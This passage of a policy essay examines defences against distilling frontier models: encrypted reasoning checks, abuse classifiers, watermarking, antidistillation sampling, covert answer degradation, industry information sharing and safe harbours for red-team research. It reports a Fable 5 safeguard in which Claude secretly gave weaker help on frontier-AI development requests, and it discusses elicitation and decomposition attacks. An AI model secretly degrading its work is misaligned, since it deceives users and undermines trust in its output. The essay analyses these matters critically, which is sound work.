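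The service now rejects a request if any block comes back with instructions, tools or messages that differ from those that produced it. This check applies to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on four slightly older models. Anthropic limited it to new accounts on those models because it sees the most distillation-related abuse among them. On some models, a block also works only for the account that created it or one linked to it, so a distiller can't easily use collected reasoning from a new account after a ban.

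Many legitimate programs edit earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation. Their developers can either rewrite the programs or tell the service to discard the affected reasoning, which can significantly increase the output they pay for.

On 12 October Anthropic reported that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Besides restricting the encrypted blocks, Anthropic had trained two classifiers to recognise attempts to extract reasoning and had banned tens of thousands of accounts. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the defence would look more effective than it is if distillers found a method that went unnoticed. KultureGeek adds that the figure does not show whether distillers have given up or moved to other providers.

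The measure also covers only reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the main teacher in the elicitation experiment, had no hidden reasoning to extract, so someone repeating that attack could ignore the encrypted blocks.

Anthropic puts its false positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags, below 0.1%. How many of the flagged requests really come from distillers then depends on how common distillation is. If $d$ is the fraction of all requests that are extraction attempts, $s$ the fraction of those that the filter catches, and $f$ the false positive rate, then

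$$\text{share of flagged requests that are real attempts} = \frac{s\,d}{s\,d + f(1-d)}$$

Suppose the filter catches 90% of attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary requests ($f$). If one request in 100 is an attempt, about 90% of flagged requests are real attempts. If one in 10,000 is, the share drops to about 8%, and the rest come from ordinary customers. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks before answering, to make repeated attempts expensive. The charge is reasonable when most flagged requests are real attempts, but hard to justify when most come from ordinary customers.

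### Limiting sensitive subjects

Of these defences, only limits on subject matter directly affect the harmless answers that an elicitation attack needs. These limits could be narrow, because the gain from the attack fell sharply when the answers covered more distant subjects.

Current limits are only partly suited to stopping elicitation attacks. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user sees a notice, according to the launch announcement quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. Switching to an older model makes sense if the answer itself is dangerous, but it does much less against an elicitation attack, because Opus 4.8 is still a strong teacher model. Claude 4 Opus, an earlier model in the same line, was already a far better teacher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

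To stop the attack, the developer would have to withhold detailed answers in the sensitive area on every strong model it sells, except from customers it has vetted. Anthropic already requires organisations to apply for Mythos, so a vetting process exists. Students and small laboratories would be hurt most, because they are less likely than a large company to get through an application.

### Marking answers

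A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's text. In one common method, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, with a new division for each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count how many of the $T$ tokens in a passage come from the favoured halves. If that count is $G$, the test is

$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

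If 560 of a passage's 1,000 tokens come from the favoured halves, $z \approx 3.8$. Chance would produce a count that high in only about one in 13,000 passages.

A student model trained on watermarked text learns some of the same preferences. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander and colleagues (2024) could detect this with high confidence when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) also reports watermarks that a developer can detect in a student.

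This would help most against a rival that sells its model. The developer could question the rival's model and check the answers against its own key. A match would be far better evidence than a model that sometimes calls itself Claude. The developer could not test a student model that a malicious individual kept private. If police later seized that model, the mark might show where its skill came from, but by then this would be useful only in court.

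### Making answers harder to learn from

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) sorts the ways of protecting a model's answers into three groups. A provider can reword the answers, plant bad training material in them, or give less information.

Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, used a more sophisticated version of the first approach. Ordinarily a model picks each next token $v$ with a probability based on $p(v)$. Their method picks it with a probability proportional to

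$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\log p(v)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(v)\right)$$

where $\tau$ controls how random the choice is and $\Delta(v)$ estimates how much that token would harm a student trained on the text. The strength $\lambda$ sets the trade-off. At zero the model writes normally, and at higher values it increasingly prefers wording that teaches badly.

Altering a model's answers to stop transfer may also make them worse for the reader. According to *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, the best earlier methods of this kind significantly reduce the teacher model's own performance, which makes them impractical. A provider could limit the damage by altering only the answers it sends to users it suspects, but it would then miss an elicitation attacker who looks like any other customer. Altering everyone's chemistry answers would give legitimate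 chemists worse answers.

### Altering answers in secret

Anthropic tried a secret defence before the government recommended one. Fable 5's system card, the technical document released with the model in June 2026, described a safeguard that the launch announcement left out. For requests aimed at developing frontier language models, Claude would make its help less effective without telling the user.

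Goldman (2026) reported on 10 June, in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, that AI researchers and developers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised, said "We made the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction.

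Three months later, the American agencies recommended that providers secretly change the responses they give suspected distillers. According to SecureWorld, providers could reduce the depth of reasoning, give a different but correct line of reasoning, or vary the style. CyberInsider adds that they could route requests to less capable models, and that the agencies meant this for cases where the provider is highly confident. The agencies recommended secrecy because a distiller who knows about the change can work around it. They advise providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes.

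The Next Web objects that every false positive would give an ordinary customer worse answers with no way of knowing. The objection is strongest when a provider reroutes customers to a weaker model. A customer who gets a different correct solution loses little, but one who pays for the best model and relies on a weaker one's engineering or medical advice could come to harm. Some grey-market resellers already cheat customers by charging for a leading model and supplying a cheaper one. A provider that did the same might have trouble defending it as a security measure, especially if its terms did not mention it.

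False alarms are also likely in predictable cases. Paganini warns that a company whose many developers heavily use shared accounts could set off the same alarms as a distiller. If it were blocked openly, the company could at least complain and explain itself.

Secrecy may also be least effective against the most capable distillers. The agencies reported that the Chinese campaigns could test answers for signs of tampering and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. Ordinary customers have no such tests, so the practice could fool those wrongly suspected for longer than the distillers it targets, although it should still raise distillers' costs.

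The agencies' exception for researchers works only if the provider knows who they are. A university team repeating the elicitation attack is itself distilling. It sends thousands of similar questions and saves the answers, so its account looks like any other distiller's. If the provider secretly weakened the answers, the student model would improve less, and the team would publish a figure that understated the danger, with no way to find the error.

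### Cooperation between developers

Someone banned by one company can go to another, and a careful attacker can split a task between companies from the start. Anthropic says it shares technical signs of distillation with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. By April 2026 the major American developers were working together on the problem, which Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* called an unusual step for such rivals.

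Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher who gave evidence to the Senate that month, favours this approach because the same information also helps against other misuse. She warned that some measures against distillation could make American companies less competitive or draw resources away from other threats. SecureWorld notes that the agencies asked for more sharing without saying who would organise it or what legal protection the companies would need.

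Sharing works best when accounts leave a trail, such as a payment card used at two companies. It would do little against an attacker with an unremarkable account at each one. To connect the pieces of a decomposition attack, the companies would have to compare the content of ordinary customers' questions, which would seriously intrude on their privacy.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also cooperated on safety testing. In the summer of 2025, each ran its own tests on the other's public models, after both relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models to allow this. They published the results that August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in its tests of factual accuracy. Around the same time, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude but said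 it would still allow safety tests.

Each company tested the other's models one at a time, so the exercise could not have shown what an attacker gains by combining them. It did show that two competitors can permit each other to run tests that their terms or safeguards would otherwise hinder.

Antitrust law limits such cooperation, because the Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026 four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, in a federal court in California. According to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow their development of AI, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Much of their case rests on events of 12 September, when Anthropic's chief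 executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and the other three companies' leaders publicly agreed.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies could begin without waiting for an antitrust exemption.

Sharing signs of fraud carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on a pace, because it does not limit what any company sells. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The risk increases if companies then refuse the same customers. If one company wrongly suspects a start-up that is building a rival model, and the others close its accounts as a result, the start-up could argue that its competitors had combined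 to shut it out. Companies can reduce this risk by sharing evidence but deciding separately how to act on it.

### When the terms forbid the experiment

Outside researchers rarely have a contact at the developer who can waive the rules for them. Anthropic's usage policy forbids repeating the elicitation attack without approval, and OpenAI's terms forbid jailbreaks. A decomposition study doesn't train a model or have to bypass safeguards, but the researcher must give the models a harmful task, which a developer could treat as prohibited use.

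The developer probably won't sue, but it can close the account halfway through the experiment. The researcher's paper would also document the breach, including the model, the method and the number of answers collected. These risks are smaller for researchers who work at a developer, which may help explain the lack of outside replications of the elicitation result.

Defences against distillation can make outside research harder, even when researchers have permission. Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning guides its answers by changing an earlier message and seeing how the reasoning changes. Anthropic's new check on encrypted blocks restricts this editing, although researchers can still have the blocks removed and let Claude reason afresh. Toner asked Congress not to let companies use intellectual property concerns as an excuse for withholding information that would help governments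 and the public understand the risks.

### A safe harbour for researchers

A safe harbour is a promise not to penalise people who meet certain conditions. Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies to make two such promises. The legal one would protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits if the researchers followed the company's rules for reporting flaws. Those rules usually require researchers to avoid harming users and to give the company time to fix a problem before they publish.

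The second promise would protect researchers' accounts. Longpre and colleagues found that companies could suspend people for research that broke their usage policies, and that their existing protections often covered only conventional security flaws. The artist Reid Southen lost several Midjourney accounts while showing that it could reproduce images from films. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let independent bodies such as universities decide who qualifies for access, or give suspended researchers a fair appeal. Otherwise a company could favour the researchers least likely to embarrass it.

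Developers have agreed to part of this. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research, though the scope remained unclear. Anthropic made Fable's hidden limits visible, so researchers can at least tell when a safeguard has affected a result.

The US government has given researchers only limited protection. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research, but that does not stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the ban on breaking technical locks. It reasoned that researchers' main obstacles were companies' terms and account suspensions, which the exemption would not have changed.

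Rules for reporting flaws also fit the elicitation attack badly, because they assume that the company can fix what the researcher found. Each of the teacher's answers was acceptable, and the danger comes from training an open model on them. People have already downloaded that model, so even if a researcher warned both developers and waited 90 days, the attack would still work.

The main objection is that an attacker could pose as a researcher. Anthropic's experience supports this to some extent, since it named educational accounts and security research programmes among the routes that people most often abused. A rival could also fund a study mainly to improve its own product.

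The objection applies mostly to the promise of access. Someone planning a chemical attack hardly worries about being sued for breach of contract, so a promise not to sue gives them almost nothing. But continued access, exemption from filters and undegraded answers would all help them. A developer could therefore offer the legal promise broadly and reserve the access for people whose identity and institution it has checked.

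For elicitation research, the developer could also ask for the experimental plan in advance, cap the number of answers, forbid release or commercial use of the student model, and require its deletion afterwards. An attacker could lie about all of this, but would have to give the developer a name and a description of the plan, neither of which an ordinary paid account would require. A rival would have more reason to lie, since it wants the student model itself, but the cap and the ban on commercial use would make the permission much less useful to it.

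Researchers without an institution would find these conditions hardest to meet. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting an outside body review applications, which would help these researchers and keep the developer from choosing who may test its models.
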